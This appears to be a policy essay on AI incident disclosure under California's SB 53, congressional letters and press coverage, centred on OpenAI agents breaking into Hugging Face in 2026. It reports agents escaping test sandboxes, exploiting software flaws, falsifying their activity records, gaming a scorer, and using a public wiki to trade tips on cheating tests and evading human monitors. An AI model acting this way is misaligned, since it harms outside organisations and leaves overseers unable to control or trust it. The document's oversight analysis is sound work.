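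Congressional committees can subpoena a company, but they have to know which documents to ask for. When Dunn questioned Clark in 2025 about a model's use of blackmail, Dunn wasn't sure which company's model it was. Additional expert staff would have helped him, and Congress could hire them without the labs' agreement, which most proposals for overseeing AI require.

Experts might still be hard to keep. Several contributors to Carnegie's report on SB 53 have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Dean Ball went to OpenAI, and Michael Chen joined the California office that receives the labs' confidential reports. Chen's move should help the state read those reports, but legislators still lack a comparable office of their own.

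### Secrecy, security and paperwork

Labs object that compulsory disclosure would give away trade secrets. They do have secrets worth protecting, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR still published its main conclusions about risk and described which important evidence was missing.

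SB 53 handles secrets in a similar way. A company can redact what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This reasonably answers the objection if someone with no stake in the company eventually reads the full text. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to do so, whereas METR's staff had at least seen the evidence.

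Security is a stronger reason for withholding details, as it was with the unpatched flaws that Mythos found. Confidential filing solves part of the problem, but a government office that held every lab's most alarming findings would be an attractive target for spies. SB 53 limits access to staff who need the information and requires only summaries, which give officials less to check.

Another objection is that the law produces only paperwork. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and does not verify that companies carry them out. A lab could comply with the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

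Supporters of SB 53 reply that it makes some lies illegal. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Supporters also see the law as a way to gather evidence for better laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators who act early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, expects the law's reports to help policymakers refine it.

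This is the best defense of a modest disclosure law, but it holds only if the law collects the right evidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the big labs' industry association, warned that reporting rules can be too broad to be useful or too narrow for meaningful oversight. SB 53's definition of an incident looks too narrow, because legislators will learn little about preventing disasters from reports that are mostly filed after someone has been hurt.

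The state now seems to agree. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals would largely address the complaint about paperwork, but they would make the law much more demanding than the one the labs have come to accept.

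The main objection for democratic oversight is that compulsory reports may only move knowledge from the company to the executive branch. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. State officials may pass incident reports to legislators but don't have to. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor an anonymized, aggregate report on the incidents each year. The law covers so few companies that an account detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company was involved, so the office will be tempted to keep its report vague.

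Since the 1970s, the intelligence committees of Congress have received classified briefings on behalf of members who can't see the material. A similar committee could read the labs' reports in full. Voters would have to trust the committee, but they could at least vote its members out. SB 53 doesn't set up such a committee. The first yearly report under the law also only has to cover critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could omit the Hugging Face hack.

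## What legislators could not find out about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside researchers and reporters have all published accounts, so readers can compare what OpenAI disclosed at each stage with what came out later. Few AI incidents allow this comparison, which makes this one a good test of whether companies disclose what legislators need.

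### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in earlier that week. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model the attacker was using. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

The table lists the main facts in the order in which they became public.

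| Date (2026) | What became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | The victim |
| July 21 | The agent ran on OpenAI's models | The company |
| July 25 | OpenAI did not notice for about a week | Reporters, from unnamed sources |
| July 28 | The models had also used accounts on four other services | The company |
| July 30 | Anthropic's models had entered three organizations' systems | The company |
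| August 4 | OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions in British government tests | The government testers |
| August 5 | OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards since May | The company, in a conference talk |
| August 5 or 6 | A Meta model had hacked another company | Reporters or the company (accounts differ) |
| August 26 | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Outside researchers, with OpenAI's cooperation |
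| August 26 | OpenAI's staff had investigated warning signs on June 27 and July 5 | The company |
| September 4 | OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki | Outside researchers and reporters |
| September 7 | OpenAI had sent the European Union an incident report about the wiki | EU officials, answering reporters |
| Mid-September | Agents had left messages on more than ten further websites | Reporters, citing investigators |
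| October 26 | Anthropic counted four models that had entered other organizations' systems, up from three | The company, in its share prospectus |

Two of these disclosures, the report to the European Union and Anthropic's prospectus, were probably made because the law required them. None of the disclosures was made because of an American AI law.

OpenAI's first account was broadly accurate but left out facts that made the company look worse. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true, but it gave the full sequence of events only in its technical report of August 26. The attack had ended on July 13. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and the next day the two companies compared evidence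 and realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

The July account also didn't mention the earlier warnings. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they shut that system down. Testing resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

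Some of the gaps are forgivable, because OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and had connected its models to the attack only a day before. It also corrected much of the record itself. It first thought that the models were trying to get the answers to their test, which looks like an honest mistake; the outside researchers later concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Leaving out the warnings of June 27 and July 5 is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's own staff had handled them within the previous month, though according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood at the time how much the agents were communicating.

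The July disclosure also reveals little about what OpenAI does when nobody else knows of an incident. By July 21, Hugging Face had hired forensic specialists and had evidence that included the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its involvement for long.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence for relying on companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found the three incidents within a day and contacted the affected organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything and might never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

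But Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either, though the earliest dated from April. It looked for them only because OpenAI had gone public. So Hugging Face's public notice seems to have led indirectly to the discovery of break-ins at three unrelated organizations.

How Meta's case became public is less clear. Mann reported it in The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources. According to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), The Information broke the story on August 6 and Meta then confirmed it. A letter to Meta from the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026), however, refers to a company disclosure dated August 5. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

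### The German wiki

The wiki is the more revealing case because no victim could have exposed OpenAI. DseWiki is a largely dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and intervened.

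Reuters published the story on September 4, citing unnamed employees who said that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but didn't say when it had learned of it. It denied that any company lawyers had pressured employees, but the reported allegation was about executives.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence. It considered the wiki incident similar to misbehavior it had already disclosed, and it said the industry had no standard for which incidents to report. Both reasons have some merit. The wiki was public, so no confidential data was at stake, and if a lab announced every odd thing its models did, the important cases would be hard to notice. TechSpot describes the messages on the other websites as closer to spam than to hacking, though posting them involved getting around restrictions.

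Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI how often its models acted outside their permissions, and the company didn't need an industry standard to answer. It replied on August 31, four days before the Reuters story. If the employees' account is right, people at OpenAI knew about the wiki by then.

### Why California received no report

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a State Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, testified that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that legislators had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

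Nobody had reported a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the law's deception clause was the only part of the definition that might have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. It covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. On August 26, the outside researchers reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts examined. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived the developer during a test that wasn't designed to provoke deception.

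The state could still reasonably answer that the researchers thought the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and that the falsifications they found were small trials. Officials could also conclude that the behavior did not meet the clause's other condition, a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But that conclusion depends on evidence that was not public when Snow testified.

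The legislators at the hearing had poor guidance on this point. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarizes SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits the deception clause.

SB 53 also requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report itself, but the incident would still have had to meet the same definition.

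Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident. The Assembly scheduled another hearing for October 27 to review how SB 53 was working. Three weeks after that date, Newsom recommended wider incident reporting.

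### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

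Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, welcomed the request because many policymakers still don't realize that a model can be dangerous before it is released.

The proposed definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, the three that Anthropic found and probably Meta's. It would probably not cover the wiki, because the site was open to anyone and held nothing confidential. It also would not clearly cover the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network, which began on June 26 and which the company discovered on July 5. A report on July 5 would have been the most useful, because it would have come before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a definition that depends on harm to outsiders, most reports would be of incidents that outsiders may already have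 noticed.

### What members of Congress asked for

At least five letters went from Congress to the labs in six weeks.

| Members | Date | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat), who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee | July 31 | A briefing from OpenAI | None |
| Lisa Blunt Rochester (Democrat) | August 7 | Answers from Meta about its safeguards and monitoring | Not known |
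| Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats | August 10 | Public release of OpenAI's logs and answers to 23 questions | August 24 |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | September 9 | From OpenAI, a list of all such incidents and of websites its agents used | September 24 |
| Josh Hawley (Republican), who chairs a Senate subcommittee | Mid-September | Answers to 16 questions and internal documents from OpenAI | October 1 |

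Ogles and Ramirez wrote the mildest letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing on why OpenAI had failed to detect the activity in real time, and said they looked forward to working with the industry. A private briefing can be more candid than a public letter, but it doesn't directly inform voters.

The longest list of questions came from Casar's group, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). The group asked when OpenAI first learned of the incident, whether anyone had warned the company, and what it still didn't know. It also asked how many times in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its permissions and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone, a question especially useful for oversight. Casar sent a separate letter to Anthropic.

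OpenAI replied a week late. It referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post and technical report, and the reports by Hugging Face, the outside researchers and a software supplier. It did not release the logs. Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" on September 2 and listed nine matters that OpenAI had not addressed. Public sources partly cover some of them.

| Unanswered, according to Casar | Closest thing to a public answer |
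|---|---|
| How often models reached the internet without permission during training or testing | OpenAI described several episodes since May but gave no total |
| Whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters reported | None from OpenAI |
| How OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, and when | A promise in July to review the incident under the framework |
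| How often internally used models had exceeded their permissions in the past year | An employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" |
| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency | A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had |
| The exact instructions and scoring incentives given to the models | A summary by the outside researchers |
| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorized action | OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe |
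| What became of the credentials and data that the models took | A partial account in the technical report |
| Whether OpenAI would guarantee no recurrence, and pause work on self-improving AI until it could | A list of planned safeguards |

The logs run to millions of entries and contain working attack methods and other people's passwords, so OpenAI had good reasons not to publish them in full. But it could have offered to show them to a committee in private.

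Most of the nine questions don't raise that problem. A count of incidents, the date on which OpenAI classified a model, or the name of an agency it had contacted would not help a hacker and would help a competitor very little. It's particularly odd that a spokesperson told a news agency the company had been in touch with law enforcement, but the company named no one in its reply to members of Congress.

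Casar was no more satisfied with Anthropic's response than with OpenAI's. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) accuses Anthropic of withholding the logs, failing to answer most of the questions fully and ignoring the one about the past year's incidents. Anthropic had said in July that it couldn't release most transcripts without exposing the organizations its models had broken into, but it promised to publish one, lightly redacted. That is a persuasive reason to withhold transcripts, but it doesn't explain why the company wouldn't say how many incidents there had been.

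Casar set a new deadline of September 15, and by then others were asking questions too. Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned about the wiki, why the company hadn't disclosed it, and whether its board or management had rejected any recommendation from its safety committee. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

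The companies could give partial answers because a letter from a member of Congress has no legal force. Committees can compel testimony and documents, but the majority party controls the committees, and Republicans had the majority in both chambers in 2026. Nolan reports that Representative Pat Ryan, a Democrat who had signed Casar's letter, promised hearings if his party won the House in November. Hawley was in a better position than the Democrats because he belonged to the majority and chaired a subcommittee.

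Senators could also learn about the incident from Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers, who was due to speak at the briefing that Bernie Sanders organized for September 16. She could tell them what she had seen, but her team had agreed not to look into several of the things the senators were asking about.

### Limits on the outside investigation

Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, both of METR, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They were unusually open about the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

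OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data the reviewers examined came from the last week of it. The period left out the first signs of trouble in May and the damage to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

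The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed it. Calvin told Mission Local that this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". OpenAI's technical report addresses some of these questions, but the researchers did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

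OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers said they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. One of the redactions they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved.

The researchers also had problems that had little to do with secrecy. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used AI agents to search it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

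OpenAI deserves some credit for the access it gave. It first planned for two days on site, then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing the researchers needed, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They called the exercise an excellent precedent, and they found errors in OpenAI's first account.

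Critics thought the terms made real independence impossible. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage has already been destroyed. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a lab's goodwill for future access, so they have to consider how hard to push. Casar complained of "hand-picked investigators".

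Blaming the researchers for this would be unfair, because they published the list of topics they had agreed to leave alone, which is how Casar and others knew what to ask about next. A complete inquiry would also have been a much bigger job. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that one covering the root causes in training could take weeks or months. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence without the airline's consent, but no American agency has the same job for AI.

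### Officials who can demand answers

State attorneys general can compel a company to produce documents, but most of the members of Congress who wrote letters could not. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were jointly seeking information. Alabama went further with a subpoena on August 24, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation.

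These investigations may uncover more than the letters did, although prosecutors usually keep what they collect confidential until they sue or settle. The officials also had imperfect information. Pennsylvania's announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never released.

European regulators may have learned about the wiki before American legislators did. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received OpenAI's incident report, but would not say when. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote that state's AI safety law, asked whether OpenAI had been answering Europe while stonewalling Congress. The date matters because a report filed in June or July would show that a legal duty had produced information OpenAI withheld from the American public, while one filed after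 the Reuters story would show only that the company reports what is already public.

### Whether the case is typical

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of two regular reviews that compare how open AI companies are. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company up to 100 points, one for each type of information it discloses about its main model and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 to about 41 in the 2025 edition, though this somewhat exaggerates the change because the researchers had revised the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

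In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades for areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. KQED reports that the edition current in July 2026 covered nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute's campaigning may make its grades harsher than another group's, but anyone can check whether a company has changed a published promise.

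Both indexes suggest that OpenAI is not unusually secretive for a large lab. They are less useful for judging how labs handle incidents, because they rely largely on what companies publish or choose to tell reviewers. Reviewers who confirm that a lab has a policy on reporting incidents still can't tell how many incidents it left unreported.

The incidents outsiders know about are also a skewed sample. Hugging Face had a security team that noticed the intruder, and the wiki's edit history was open to anyone. Outsiders have no such way to detect an incident that stays inside a lab's own network. In July, KQED warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean nothing had happened there, and Meta's case emerged two weeks later.

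Anthropic's review is a starting point for a better estimate. Of the 141,006 test runs it covered, six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but labs run a very large number of such tests. The figure covers only cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and it depends on Anthropic's search of its own records.

An independent body would need to audit every major lab to find out whether the Hugging Face case is typical. It would draw random samples of test and internal-use records, apply one definition of an incident, and compare the results with what each lab had disclosed. The wiki would look like an exception if the auditors found few serious incidents that labs knew about but had not disclosed, but if there were many, company publications would be a poor basis for oversight, even with longer system cards. Casar's question about the past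 year involves much the same comparison at a single company, and OpenAI could answer it without waiting for an audit.

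## How journalism and social media select and amplify warnings

Reuters learned about the German wiki from OpenAI employees and published the story before the company had mentioned it. Reporting like this gives legislators new information. A journalist who only summarizes a system card or a resignation post spreads information that was already public, and can leave out important details, as happened with the blackmail test.

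### Which risks the press covers

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage in six countries. The researchers gathered links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and could download 31,252 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that described AI's effects and summarized each harm they mentioned, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. It then sorted the harms into seven categories from a catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT. Tested against 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned cases.

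The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of the seven kinds of harm. One article could mention several.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
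| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Extinction has no category of its own. It falls mostly under failures of AI systems, which 20.0% of the American articles mentioned. That category also includes chatbots that are merely unreliable, so probably well under a fifth of the articles were about losing control of AI.

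American outlets' coverage also differed by political leaning. Outlets that a fact-checking website rates as right-wing mentioned deliberate misuse in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1%, more than any other group. For left-wing outlets, the figures were 36.2% and 24.9%. Within these categories, right-wing outlets complained that AI companies were suppressing conservative opinions, while left-wing outlets wrote about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition and about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. When they covered failures of AI systems, right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and left-wing outlets more about weak safeguards. The right-wing figures come from only about 460 articles.

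The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't download articles behind paywalls, where many specialist AI reporters publish. The study also ends almost two years before the warnings of September 2026.

North American coverage is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two AI models to extract the moral of each story from 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and from 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or not at all. North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to teach caution than those from the other regions, but adjusting for how negative each article was reduced the gap to 5.0 points.

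That adjustment may go too far, since a warning about AI is likely to make an article count as negative. In a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, about 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of other articles from the region. The North American press did not cover AI with more alarm than other topics, at least until September 2024, when the sample ends.

### Who gets quoted

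In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* concludes that outlets often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found largely positive coverage.

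A more recent study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found an even larger share for industry in *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. The *Times* called industry employees "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". These findings give some support to Emily Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as authorities, though they cover only three months of one newspaper.

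These counts can't show whether reporters checked what their sources told them. Even a careful story about an unreleased model has to start with people at the lab. A large share of industry sources also doesn't mean that the coverage is favorable, because a story that quotes Coxon and Hubinger on extinction counts as industry-sourced, just like a story about a new chatbot.

Some stories do a little to check a company's claims. In June 2025, Axios built a column around a question from Dario Amodei, who wondered why nobody asks of AI's optimists and pessimists, "what if they're right?" The reporters also counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. The count shows that other insiders shared the worry, but not whether they were right.

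### Three resignations on X

On social media, users and a ranking algorithm do much of the selecting that newspaper editors do. Lichtenberg compares the view counts of three resignation posts on X. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours, and Jacob Coxon's post that September passed 100 million within days.

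X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, even if the user scrolls past it, and can count someone twice if they see the post on a phone and later on a laptop. The total includes people who shared the post to make fun of it, but leaves out those who only saw a screenshot or heard about it on television. Lichtenberg treats views as accounts when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" show how respectable talk of extinction has become. Many fewer accounts probably saw the post, and the people who saw it did not necessarily agree with it.

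Still, the gap between Coxon and the others is far too large to be an accident of counting.

### Why Coxon's post spread

One possible explanation is that Coxon's post was more frightening. Lichtenberg calls Leike's "nearly identical", but Leike complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety and Sharma warned of several crises at once, while Coxon wrote about AI killing everyone within a few years. Wording can matter a lot online. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, YouTuber Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment initially flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

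Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers. Data centers were not a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. In three separate trackers, public opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71% of Americans opposed to a data center in their area. Opposition was lower on other questions. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% opposed a data center in their community and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it over the summer.

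People who already resented AI companies were probably more willing to believe the worst of them. But Sharma posted his letter just as opinion was turning, and Coxon's later post got a hundred times as many views, while opposition had only roughly doubled. Growing resentment could still explain the difference, since a small change in an audience can decide whether a post keeps spreading, but the size of the gap suggests that something else also contributed. Someone angry about an electricity bill also doesn't necessarily care about superintelligence.

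Lichtenberg also points to the support Coxon received from colleagues who were still in their jobs, especially Hubinger. Their statements helped the story in the press, because reporters could write about several insiders rather than one man who had quit. They are a less convincing explanation for the post's spread on X. The post had over 110 million views by the next day, about when the endorsements appeared, and the colleagues probably responded because it was already getting attention.

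Events are a better explanation than either. OpenAI's models had broken into another company in July, so a forecast that AI would soon "hack anything" no longer sounded far-fetched. Senator Chris Murphy, one of the first politicians to react to Coxon, had already written in August that OpenAI's disclosure "should scare the hell out of everyone", as Transformer reported. The labs' leaders had also just become gloomier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote two days before Coxon's post that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd". Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders gave similar warnings that week, according to Axios. Sharma had no similar events or statements to support him in February.

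The least flattering explanation is an availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples. A claim seems more plausible when they hear it repeatedly, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Some also repeat it to avoid looking callous or out of touch. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

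Luck can play a large part in such a process. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants were placed in one of eight groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. All eight groups chose from the same songs, but a hit in one group could do poorly in another.

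The press may have prolonged the spread of Coxon's warning by treating its view count as news. Axios reported the count the next day, and *Fortune* soon ran an article about why this warning had "broken the internet" when others had not. Readers of either article learned that many people had seen the claim, which makes the claim feel important without adding evidence for it.

The cascade explanation is hard to test on a single case because almost any popular post fits it. An hourly record of views and reposts would help show whether the post took off before or after the endorsements, and whether accounts that had complained about data centers shared it early. X has that record. X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls xAI, a competitor of both companies that Coxon criticized. Nothing suggests that X promoted the post because of that rivalry, but outsiders can't check.

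### "Escape" or "lab leak"

When AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems in 2026, much of the press called it an escape. The editorial board of *The Washington Post*, quoted in *Transformer*, objected that "escape" suggested an actor that had "schemed past its keepers". The board preferred "lab leak" because a leak is the fault of the people who failed to prevent it.

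*They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, takes its title from the headline of an August 10 article by the Post's newsroom. The website of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, carried an article titled *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). On the political right, the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* used the language of lab leaks and compared the incidents to experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

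In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and tweets and interviewed 57 people who work in AI. They found that one of the main disagreements was over whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike mind, and that people struggle to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. A reader who pictures an escaping mind will probably want a way to shut it down, while one who pictures a leak is more likely to want rules for laboratories. The kill switch looks like the weaker remedy here, because people can only use it once they know a model is misbehaving, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff at both companies did not notice at first what their models were doing.

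"Escape" is a fair word for what happened at OpenAI, whether or not a model can want anything. The company was supposed to keep its models offline, but the models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. "Leak" better describes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic. Meta's model got out because an outside testing firm, Irregular, had reportedly set up the test environment incorrectly, and the firm said Anthropic's incidents involved the same fault.

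The editorial board also assumed too quickly that the word "escape" absolves companies of responsibility. The Economist's *Should AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* offers a counterexample in its title. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger that escapes is legally liable, even if the keeper was careful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* similarly argues that the labs are responsible for their models and do not fully control them.

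### Axios against Amodei

The other dispute concerned an Axios report about Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people at the company believed humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. They described "a consensus" among "some employees", which leaves unclear how many employees held this view.

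She also quoted Amodei's public statements. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies had them. In 2024 he imagined AI systems running research teams and giving orders to humans, and described an economy in which AI might decide how to distribute resources, perhaps following human values. Mills included his view that people should stay in charge in "many cases", even where they would make worse decisions than AI.

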